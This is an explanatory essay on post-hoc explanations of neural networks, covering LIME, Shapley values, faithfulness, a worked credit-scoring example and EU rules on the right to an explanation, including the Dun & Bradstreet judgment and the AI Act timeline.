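# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks: how they simplify, and how to test whether they are faithful

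## How explanations of a neural network are made after the fact

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a person or a second program produces separately from the model's own computation. It has to be far smaller than the network for anyone to be able to read it. Lenders produce such explanations when a model turns down a loan application, and engineers use them to find out why a model went wrong. A global explanation covers a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, while a local explanation accounts for one output for one input. Both kinds leave out detail. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes explanations as by nature simplified, and possibly imprecise, approximations of a model's internal workings.

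### What a network computes, and why its weights do not explain it

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a credit model, the inputs might describe an applicant's borrowing record, and the output might be a single number for the risk of default. The network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results feed the next layer. Training means repeatedly running the network on many past examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers therefore choose the learning process but do not specify what the network learns.

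A single unit can be perfectly readable. Let h equal 1 if an applicant has a short credit history and 0 otherwise, and let u do the same for high utilization, meaning that the applicant already uses most of their available credit. A unit that computes max(0, h + u − 1) outputs 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. McCulloch and Pitts similarly set every connection in their small networks by hand to compute logical functions. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) contrasts those legible weights with massive trained networks, which perform better but are less legible.

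Anyone who holds a model can print all of its weights, but they are hard to interpret because each weight has its effect only in combination with the others. Training could spread the small test above over hundreds of units that also take part in unrelated work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons and whole layers do not always correspond to single computations that a person could name. A model's structure also need not match the features that people would use for the same decision, so interpretation would remain hard even for someone able to inspect the model, as *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) notes.

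Researchers have made some progress in interpreting the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues broke the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into parts that they found highly interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could identify the inputs on which removing a single weight changes the model's predictions. In networks with few active connections, 12 to 31% of weights passed this test, a higher share than in ordinary dense networks. Other work, cited in *Weight Oracles* (2026), predicted networks' performance almost perfectly from statistics of their weights alone. But predicting a model's accuracy, or describing what one weight does across all inputs, does not yet explain why a particular input led to a particular output, such as why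 an applicant was declined.

### Five kinds of explanation

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a weighted sum or a short list of rules, that an analyst fits to imitate the network. People then study the surrogate instead of the network. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. A surrogate with high fidelity may still compute those outputs differently from the network.

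A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. An analyst can get these numbers by deleting a feature and recording how the output changes, by calculating how steeply the output responds to small changes in the feature, or by reading the coefficients of a surrogate. Surrogates and attributions therefore overlap, since one fitted weighted sum can serve as a surrogate and supply an attribution.

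A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few highlighted words, presented without numerical scores as the reason for the output. A common way to produce one is to keep the few features with the highest attributions, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its "principal reasons". The resulting letter, called an adverse action notice, works as a rationale because it names factors and need not quantify them.

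A circuit is a subset of a network's internal parts that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that it should be the smallest such subset. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or replacing a part and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits for closing brackets and for choosing gendered possessive pronouns.

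A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer, and the reply is called a self-explanation. Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It is not strictly post-hoc, but readers also use it to explain why the model gave that answer. Both kinds of text are easy to follow, but this is not evidence that they match the model's computation.

### A credit model with one joint effect

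Shanklin and colleagues give a small invented case that makes these methods easy to check. A model estimates an applicant's log-odds of default, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Adding 4 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 55. Four yes-or-no factors matter: short history (H), high utilization (U), delinquency, meaning a record of missed payments (D), and recent inquiries, meaning recent applications for credit (Q). With each factor equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, and with c for the log-odds of an approved applicant who has none of them,

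log-odds = c + 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × Q.

The 4 is added only if an applicant has both a short history and high utilization. An applicant with all four factors scores 9.5 above c. No such formula would be available for a real network, but here anyone can check an explanation against it.

### LIME: fitting a weighted sum around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME builds a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the network on inputs similar to one case. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

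1. Write the case as a row of ones, each standing for something a person can recognise, such as a word, a patch of an image or a factor in a credit file. Make many comparison inputs, which are changed versions of the original, by switching random selections of the ones to zero.
2. Run every comparison input through the network and record the output.
3. Give each comparison input a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²). The analyst chooses the width σ.
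4. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs by least squares, so that errors on nearby inputs count for more, and keep only as many features as a person can take in. The coefficients are the explanation.

In the credit model, a wide setting ranks delinquency and inquiries highest, while a narrow one ranks history and utilization highest, even though the model is the same. Four factors allow only sixteen versions of the applicant, so one can query them all, keep every factor, and fit a weighted sum plus a constant to the log-odds. Delinquency gets a coefficient of 3 and inquiries 2.5 at any width. History and utilization each get 2 if all sixteen versions count equally, about 2.7 if every changed factor halves a version's weight, and about 3.6 if every change cuts the weight to a tenth. Their coefficients rise because history and utilization add 4 only when both are present, so removing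 either one loses the whole 4 if the other is still there. The narrower the width, the more of the weight falls on versions where the other is still there.

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo raise another concern about using LIME to explain loan refusals. A refusal invites comparison between the declined applicant and an approved one. The two may differ greatly, and a weighted sum fitted around one may be very inaccurate for the other. How well the weighted sum matches the network therefore needs to be tested separately.

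### Shapley values: averaging over every order

The alternative that Nair and colleagues adopt descends from a 1953 result in game theory, by Lloyd Shapley, on dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. The analyst starts from a reference input, whose values stand for "feature absent". For a loan this can be the profile of an approved applicant. The analyst then switches the features one by one to the declined applicant's values and records how far the output moves at each switch. Since the size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, the analyst repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders. For feature i among M features,

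φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The four factors in the credit model can be switched in 24 orders. History adds 4 in the twelve orders where it switches after utilization and nothing in the other twelve, so its average is 2. By the same reasoning, the average for utilization is also 2. Delinquency always adds 3 and inquiries always add 2.5. The four averages sum to 9.5, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference.

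Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: that exact sum, a value of zero for any absent feature, and a value that never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also found a replacement for the closeness weights in LIME's third step that makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, so the two methods are more closely related than they appear. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires an output for every subset of features, which means sixteen outputs for the credit model and over a billion for a model with thirty features, so programs usually approximate them by sampling.

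The proof does not determine which reference input to use. If the approved applicant already had high utilization, history would receive the full 4 and utilization nothing, but the total would still be exactly 9.5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point for credit scoring that an attribution that adds up accounts for the chosen contrast but is not evidence that the contrast was the right one.

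Even with a sensible reference, the values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 can mislead the applicant. A letter with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, Shanklin and colleagues observe, the letter would give the applicant no cause to check it. The attribution does point to the right factors, since all four matter and it includes nothing irrelevant. What it hides is how they combine. Three different models would in fact yield the same four numbers:

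| Effect of short history and high utilization on the log-odds | Shapley values of the pair | Fall after correcting history alone | Fall after correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, only if both occur | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 for each, independently | 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, if at least one occurs | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not solve this problem. In the last row, that method would give both factors zero, although together they account for 4. The main reason for using Shapley values here is that they divide a joint effect between the factors, which avoids counting it twice. But someone who wants to know what to fix also needs to know that the effect comes from the combination.

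### Faithful, plausible and accurate

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what made the model behave as it did, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose the lender's letter gave low income as the reason. Most readers would find this convincing, but the formula has no term for income, so the letter would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that this combination may be the worst. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

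Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) describe two extreme kinds of explanation in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but unconvincing. An analyst could also ask people which features they would use themselves and present their answers as the explanation, which would be convincing but have nothing to do with the model. Human approval therefore cannot test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Researchers have devised scores that do not rely on human approval, but different scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

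An explanation's faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. If the declined applicant would have repaid every loan, the model was wrong, but an explanation of its output could still be faithful. A model can also be accurate on test data while relying on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME attributed its predictions to irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". Lyu and colleagues point out that in such cases either the model really does use the strange words or the explanation is unfaithful. Here the data favour the first possibility. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a model trained on them could easily have learned to associate the word with atheism.

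### Models that are readable by design

Developers can avoid the problem by building a model that people can understand directly. Every branch of a small decision tree is a rule that a person can read, and the credit formula above would need no separate explanation if a lender used it as the actual model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has trained credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the company cited interpretability as a reason.

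Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation is partly wrong. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features.

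A weighted sum with thousands of terms or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" models should face the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc explanations. Their cautionary example is attention, a component that assigns visible weights to the words of a text. These weights may not show how important each word is, although many researchers once read them that way. They are applied to the outputs of earlier, opaque layers, which may already have mixed the words together, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. Madsen and colleagues also report that industry mostly relies on post-hoc explanations, even for assessing loans. Many firms lack the expertise to build a competitive readable model, so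 they take a general-purpose network off the shelf and think about explaining it later.

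## Choosing between a general explanation before deployment and an explanation of one case at runtime

A firm that adopts an opaque network and only later thinks about explaining it can produce a global explanation (or general explanation) of the model before deployment, or local explanations (or case explanations) of individual outputs at runtime, when people are using them. The choice depends mostly on who is asking and what that person has to decide.

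### Who needs which explanation

McDermid and colleagues list six reasons why people ask for explanations: to get a clearer view of the model, to check that it complies with the law, to judge how far to trust an output, to give informed consent or take control, to challenge a decision, and to improve the system. They drew the list from their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and they say that it still needs empirical study. Matching the reasons to people and times gives roughly this scheme:

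| Person | What the explanation is for | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Deciding whether to approve the system | Before deployment | General |
| Company offering the system | Gaining confidence in it and showing compliance | Before deployment | General |
| Clinician | Deciding whether to act on an output | With the output | Case, with a general explanation as background |
| Patient or loan applicant | Challenging a decision | With the output, or later in a legal dispute | Case |
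| Accident investigator | Finding the cause and preventing a repeat | After the incident | Both |

A regulator considering a new system has no particular output to ask about and needs to know how the system will treat future patients or applicants. Only a general explanation addresses that. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the regulator also look at adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause the model to make errors, and at the training examples that most influenced the model.

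A clinician has to decide whether to act on a model's output for one patient. For this purpose, McDermid and colleagues favour counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would have produced a different output. The clinician may also have information the model did not receive, such as a biopsy result. Knowing which inputs most affected the output makes it easier to judge whether this information should override the output.

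An investigator needs a case explanation of the output that caused the harm and a general one to find out whether the same fault would recur. A court may also need both, because an applicant challenges one refusal but the applicant's lawyer may want to know whether the model disadvantages a whole group. Computing an explanation after the model has produced its output also requires the right data, as Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. A company therefore has to decide before deployment to keep the inputs and the version of the model that processed them.

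### Two networks with nearly equal accuracy

McDermid and colleagues use an example from intensive care to show what an approver can learn from a general explanation. Patients must come off a mechanical ventilator at the right time, and two neural networks predicted whether a patient would be ready within the next hour. The developers trained the networks on 1,839 admissions, tuned them on another 229 and tested them on a further 231. A convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across its input, was right 86.5% of the time, and an ordinary deep network was right 87.1% of the time. McDermid and colleagues say these figures give little reason to prefer one network over the other.

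They then applied an attribution method called DeepLIFT, which compares how strongly each unit responds to the actual input and to a reference input, then converts the differences into a score for each input feature. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero in the convolutional network, while age and gender mattered more in the deep network. Both networks relied heavily on a scale of how alert the patient was. The convolutional network also gave more importance to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation, which a clinician would normally consider.

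With only the accuracy figures, an approver would have had no particular reason to ask about gender. With the scores, the approver can ask why the deep network uses gender and whether it errs more often for women or for men. But the scores do not show that the convolutional network is fairer. McDermid and colleagues warn against that inference because making a model formally blind to a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias, since other features can carry the same information. For instance, the depth of a breath depends partly on body size, which differs on average between men and women.

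The match with clinical practice makes the scores for the convolutional network plausible, but it cannot show that DeepLIFT represented either network faithfully, and the comparison relies on DeepLIFT alone. An approver would do well to use the scores to decide what to ask the developer.

### A rule that is right for 97.2% of applicants

Even an accurate general explanation can fail particular people, as the credit model shows. Suppose that 20% of applicants have a delinquency, 30% have recent inquiries, and 5% have both a short history and high utilization, and that these three conditions occur independently. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 2 above c. A delinquency adds 3, recent inquiries add 2.5, and a short history combined with high utilization adds 4, so any one of the three conditions is enough for a refusal.

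One way to build a general explanation is to average every applicant's Shapley values, using an applicant with none of the factors as the reference. Inquiries come first with 0.75 (2.5 × 0.3), followed by delinquency with 0.6 (3 × 0.2). The combination of history and utilization adds 4 for 5% of applicants, which averages 0.2. The two factors share this equally, so they come last with 0.1 each.

An analyst who wanted a short rule would naturally drop the last two and write "refuse for delinquency or inquiries". The rule compares with the model as follows:

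| Applicants | Share | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three conditions | 53.2% | Approves | Approves |
| Delinquency, inquiries or both, without the combination | 41.8% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Delinquency, inquiries or both, with the combination | 2.2% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only the combination of short history and high utilization | 2.8% | Refuses | Approves |

The five-word rule matches the model on 97.2% of applicants. It is wrong about the other 2.8%, whom the model refuses only for history and utilization. Among 10,000 applicants, that is 280 people, or about 6% of all refusals. If one of them asked for a reason, the rule would imply that the lender should have approved the loan.

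The rule would also mislead the 2.2% in the third row. It correctly predicts that they will be refused but omits one of the reasons. An applicant in this group who cleared every delinquency and inquiry would expect approval under the rule, but would still score 4 and be refused again.

Adding "or for a short history together with high utilization" makes the rule exact for this model. But the analyst can see this only because the formula is available, and the longer rule would raise the match by just 2.8 points. A network with thirty yes-or-no factors has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, any of which might have its own effect. No readable explanation can cover them all, so a general explanation has to leave out combinations that are rare in the population, even though such a combination may be the whole reason for the outcome for the few applicants who have it.

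How much this matters depends on the purpose. The short rule is enough for a bank manager who wants to know what the model mostly relies on, but not for a regulator who wants to know how the model treats people new to credit, because those people all have short credit histories.

### What one refusal can show about the model

The opposite mistake is to explain one case correctly and then treat the explanation as a description of the model. For example, an applicant with a short history, high utilization and nothing else on file scores 4. The lender can truthfully write that either a longer history or lower utilization would have led to approval. A journalist who reads the letter might conclude that the model refuses people for having both. Applied to the whole population, that rule would match the model on only 58.2% of applicants and miss 89% of the refusals.

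The looser conclusion that the model penalises short histories would also be wrong, because an applicant with a short history but low utilization and a clean record scores 0 and gets the loan. A case explanation for that applicant would show that history made no difference, which would be equally misleading about the model as a whole.

The same factor can play a different role for different applicants. Among applicants with a delinquency, 66.5% have no other problem, so clearing it reverses their refusal. The others also have recent inquiries, the combination, or both, and any of these would keep them above the cutoff. Mittelstadt makes the general point that a local approximation is accurate only for one slice of the model. There is a trade-off between how simple the approximation is, how much insight it gives and how large a slice it covers.

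Reading more cases helps, but an auditor who drew 20 refusals at random and explained each one perfectly would still have a 29% chance of drawing none that rested on the combination alone. With 50 refusals, the chance falls to about 5%. A rarer combination would require a larger sample. The auditor could instead deliberately pick applicants with short histories, but only if they already suspected that history matters.

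### When a general explanation must be redone

A general explanation describes one version of a model on one range of inputs, and it goes out of date when either changes. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students, and the share of applicants with both a short history and high utilization rises from 5% to 15%. The short rule then matches the model on 91.6% of applicants, down from 97.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. The model rejects the other 8.4% on grounds that the rule omits.

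Inputs of an entirely new kind cause a worse problem, since nobody has tested the explanation on anything like them. McDermid and colleagues mention that the training data for a self-driving car may have to cover every sort of road junction in the country where it will drive. The same applies to an explanation of how the car handles junctions. If the manufacturer sells the car in a country with different junctions, no evidence supports the old explanation there, and it may be wrong without any sign of error.

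Even a seemingly small update to the model can do more damage to an explanation than a change in the inputs. Suppose the lender keeps the formula but raises the cutoff from 2 to 2.75. Inquiries, which add 2.5, are then no longer enough for a refusal. The short rule becomes wrong about the 22.8% of applicants who have only inquiries and remains wrong about the 2.8% who have only the combination, so its match with the model drops to 74.4%. The average Shapley values of the log-odds don't change, because they don't depend on the cutoff, so someone who monitored only the attributions would miss the update.

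A lender that relies on a general explanation should check it against the model after every update, including changes to the cutoff, and should repeat the check on recent applicants even if the model hasn't changed. It should measure agreement on refusals separately, since overall agreement can stay high simply because most applicants have clean files.

Case explanations can also provide a warning when conditions change after deployment. McDermid and colleagues suggest that they could be used at that stage to revise an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy, but they do not report a trial. This would work quite well in the credit model. When 5% of applicants have both a short history and high utilization, about 11% of refusals involve that combination. After the advertising campaign, the share would be 29%. A lender that counted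 the factors in its case explanations would notice the shift.

A case explanation does not go out of date in the same way, because whether it is correct depends only on what one version of the model did with one input. But the advice people take from it can become outdated. An applicant who spends a year building up a longer history may come back to a different model with a different cutoff. Unless the lender has promised to keep the old criteria, "a longer history would have led to approval" applies only to the past decision.

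### What limits an explanation at runtime

The time available to explain a case varies widely. McDermid and colleagues report that DeepLIFT took one to two minutes on a modest computer to produce the intensive-care results, which is acceptable when the prediction concerns the next hour. A driver whose car has just braked may have a second or two. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find explanations useful at the moment of decision. They suggest that a manufacturer might reasonably choose a more powerful network, as long as investigators can still explain its outputs after an incident.

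The computation required depends on the method. Perturbation methods such as LIME become slow as the number of features grows, because every changed input requires another run of the model. Suppose a lender used LIME with 1,000 comparison inputs for each refusal. The model would refuse 4,680 of every 10,000 applications, and explaining those refusals would take 4.68 million runs, compared with 10,000 for the decisions themselves. Gradient methods, which calculate how steeply the output responds to each feature, can be much more efficient, but they need access to the inside of the network. A lender that buys its scores from another company may not have that access.

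More seriously, the person who receives a case explanation usually has to use it before anyone has checked it. Analysts can compare a general explanation with thousands of past cases before a regulator reads it, but a clinician first sees the explanation of today's output while the patient is waiting. The developer can test the explanation method on past patients, but those tests can't establish whether it has worked for this patient, who may be unlike them. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in an explanation that looks more rigorous and complete than it is, and a clinician under time pressure seems especially vulnerable to this.

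When the decision can wait, some checks are easy to run. A lender has time between refusing an applicant and sending the letter. If the letter is going to say that a longer history would have led to approval, the lender can change that one factor and run the model again. This would confirm the statement for the applicant who scores 4, but show that it is wrong for the applicant with all four factors, whose score would fall only from 9.5 to 5.5, still too high for approval.

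Some researchers hope that systems will eventually explain themselves, detecting when something needs explaining and adapting the explanation to the user. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies related to this aim, from a search that ran to April 2025. Most of the approaches were still conceptual, and the field had no standard way to evaluate them.

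### What EU law requires

European Union law provides for both kinds of explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such a decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 13 uses the same words for what a company must tell people when it collects their data. No decision has been made at that stage, so the information can only be general.

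For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15 gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. CK asked how the company had reached this result. It replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Viennese court that heard the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion.

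The dispute then concerned how much an explanation must contain. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the company's account. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand and use to contest the decision.

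The Court added that the Viennese court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the credit model, the applicant who scores 4 would be told that they need either a longer history or lower utilization. The applicant with all four factors would be told to correct the delinquency, the inquiries, and either history or utilization. These short messages each explain one case without revealing the formula.

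The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, although the Court did not use that term. An explanation that says the data were weighted equally is no use to CK if the company weighted them differently, however easy it is to follow. The judgment does not settle how close an approximation has to be. A lender that explained its network through a surrogate would be describing the principles that the surrogate applied, so it would need evidence that the network worked in the same way, at least for the applicant in question.

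Companies cannot avoid the duty just by citing trade secrets. They must show the data protection authority or a court the information they consider protected, and that body then decides how much of it the person may see.

The EU's AI Act separates the two kinds more clearly. *Article 13* covers high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as banks and hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to *Recital 72*, the systems must be transparent before they go on the market. Developers must therefore give a general explanation to the bank, not the applicant.

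*Article 86* instead gives a right to the affected person. If a deployer bases a significant adverse decision on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can ask the deployer to explain that individual case, including the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right can also cover decisions that fall outside the GDPR right because a person, such as a loan officer, made the final choice. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

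The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment also applies to Article 86, since both concern meaningful explanations that people can act on. That seems reasonable. BEUC also wants the explanation to help people detect breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This goes well beyond the wording of Article 86, and a list of the main elements of a refusal would rarely reveal such breaches.

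### What applies in December 2026

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and the 2025 judgment is its current interpretation. For now, a refused applicant in the EU can most safely rely on this right.

The duty on developers in Article 13 of the AI Act does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July. It will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, it will begin on 2 August 2028.

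Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. *Article 113* sets the Act's general starting date as 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not in any of the postponed sections, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that the right therefore does not yet apply.

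Two cases before the Court of Justice concern Article 86. One of them, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), arose from a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the Sofia court asked, among other things, whether a consumer can demand an explanation or even the algorithm itself. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded in May that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

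Under the amended Article 111, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that left the design of its credit model alone could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, even if its general explanation went out of date. For example, if the share of applicants with short histories and high utilization tripled, the bank would need to redo the explanation although the model's design had not changed.

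## Judging what a simplified explanation may leave out

EU law does not settle how much an explanation may leave out. Some critics think that post-hoc explanations leave out so much that they do not explain the network at all. Others reply that scientists simplify all the time and still come to understand things. They are largely right that an explanation can simplify and still give understanding, but it does not follow that a given post-hoc explanation does.

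### The rationalization objection

People rationalize when they justify a decision with reasons that did not lead to it. In 2021 Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations of medical AI are rationalizations, calling their apparent benefit "fool's gold" and the resulting understanding "ersatz". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection from two claims. An explanation computes something different from the network, as when LIME fits a weighted sum to a system with many layers, and its outputs sometimes differ from the network's. According to the objection, if both claims are true, the explanation probably gives no significant understanding of the network.

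Both facts hold for the short rule about the credit model, "refuse for delinquency or inquiries". The rule doesn't use log-odds, and it approves some applicants whom the model refuses. Fleisher accepts that both facts hold in general and, like Rudin, thinks some disagreement between an explanation and its model is unavoidable.

Experiments also support the critics. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. In another study, people trusted explanations with no real content about as much as genuine ones. These results are good reasons to test a method before relying on it, but they do not show that an explanation must work like the network, or always agree with it, to be useful.

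### What scientists misrepresent on purpose

Fleisher replies that scientific models fail both requirements too. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They do interact, and the law's predictions go wrong at high pressure. Yet a student who learns the law understands gases better than before. Philosophers call a deliberate misrepresentation like this an idealization.

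A simplified explanation can also include false assumptions. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. To explain how such sharing could evolve, biologists model it as a game that two bats play repeatedly, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the false assumptions remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-run benefit of sharing.

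Fleisher finds the same qualities in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow. It gives unimportant input features a value of zero, which shows the reader what to ignore, and it concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people can make. Fleisher treats these qualities only as evidence that a misrepresentation is a useful idealization, because a badly mistaken model can also be simple. The explanation still has to predict what the network does. Fleisher concedes that current methods often fall short of this. LIME and Shapley values can disagree about which input features mattered, and attackers can fool some methods.

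Páez reaches a similar position in *Axe the X in XAI*. On this view, people understand a system if they can use it successfully and correctly infer what would happen if things were different. A surrogate then needs only to be "true enough" for those inferences. Hatherley and colleagues add some evidence of practical benefit. In one study, radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when an AI system highlighted regions of the X-ray than with the system alone. But the highlights, faithful or not, might have helped simply by directing the radiologists' attention.

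Fleisher's analogy passes quickly over a difference between gases and networks. Physicists know when the gas law is safe to use because they can derive a longer equation whose terms for the interactions between molecules shrink towards zero at low pressure. Nobody has such an equation for a large network. Fleisher answers that scientists often have no independent access to what they study either, and must judge their models by how well they predict. But analysts of networks, unlike biologists, can run the system they study on any input they like, so they can often test whether something they left out matters.

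### When an omission is legitimate

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts the gas law with an idealization that failed. In 2021 RIVM, the Dutch health institute, modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but those in the Dutch model distorted what people were using the model to find out.

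Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's rule that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The bat model seems to break this rule because it distorts population size, which affects how a trait spreads. The model is easier to defend if the rule is applied to the question being asked, because population size matters much less to why sharing is beneficial in the long run than to how fast it spreads.

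Sullivan proposes ways to turn the rule into a test. The "map" test requires the explanation to give the same output as the model on every input. The "elimination" test requires the model's decision to stay the same when an analyst removes any features the explanation treats as irrelevant. The analyst can relax either test so that it only has to hold with some minimum probability.

An explanation can match every recorded output of a model and still identify the wrong feature. Suppose every applicant with a delinquency also has a debt collector's flag, which the model ignores. A rule based on the flag instead of the delinquency would make no mistakes on those applicants. The elimination test would reveal the error, because removing the delinquency and keeping the flag would turn some refusals into approvals.

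Now take the applicant with all four factors, who scores 9.5 above c when the cutoff is 2, and suppose the lender explains the refusal by delinquency and inquiries alone. Removing the short history, the high utilization or both lowers the score to 5.5, which is still a refusal. The explanation passes the elimination test. Whether leaving out the combination does any harm depends on the question:

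| Question about the applicant with all four factors | Model | Explanation without the combination | Effect of the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lender refuse? | Yes (9.5) | Yes (5.5) | Harmless |
| Would clearing the delinquency alone lead to approval? | No (6.5) | No (2.5) | Harmless |
| Would clearing the delinquency and the inquiries lead to approval? | No (4) | Yes (0) | Misleading |
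| How many times higher are the odds of default than for someone with no factors? | About 13,400 | About 245 | Misleading |

A lender could ignore the combination for this applicant if it only had to decide yes or no, but not if it also set interest rates by risk.

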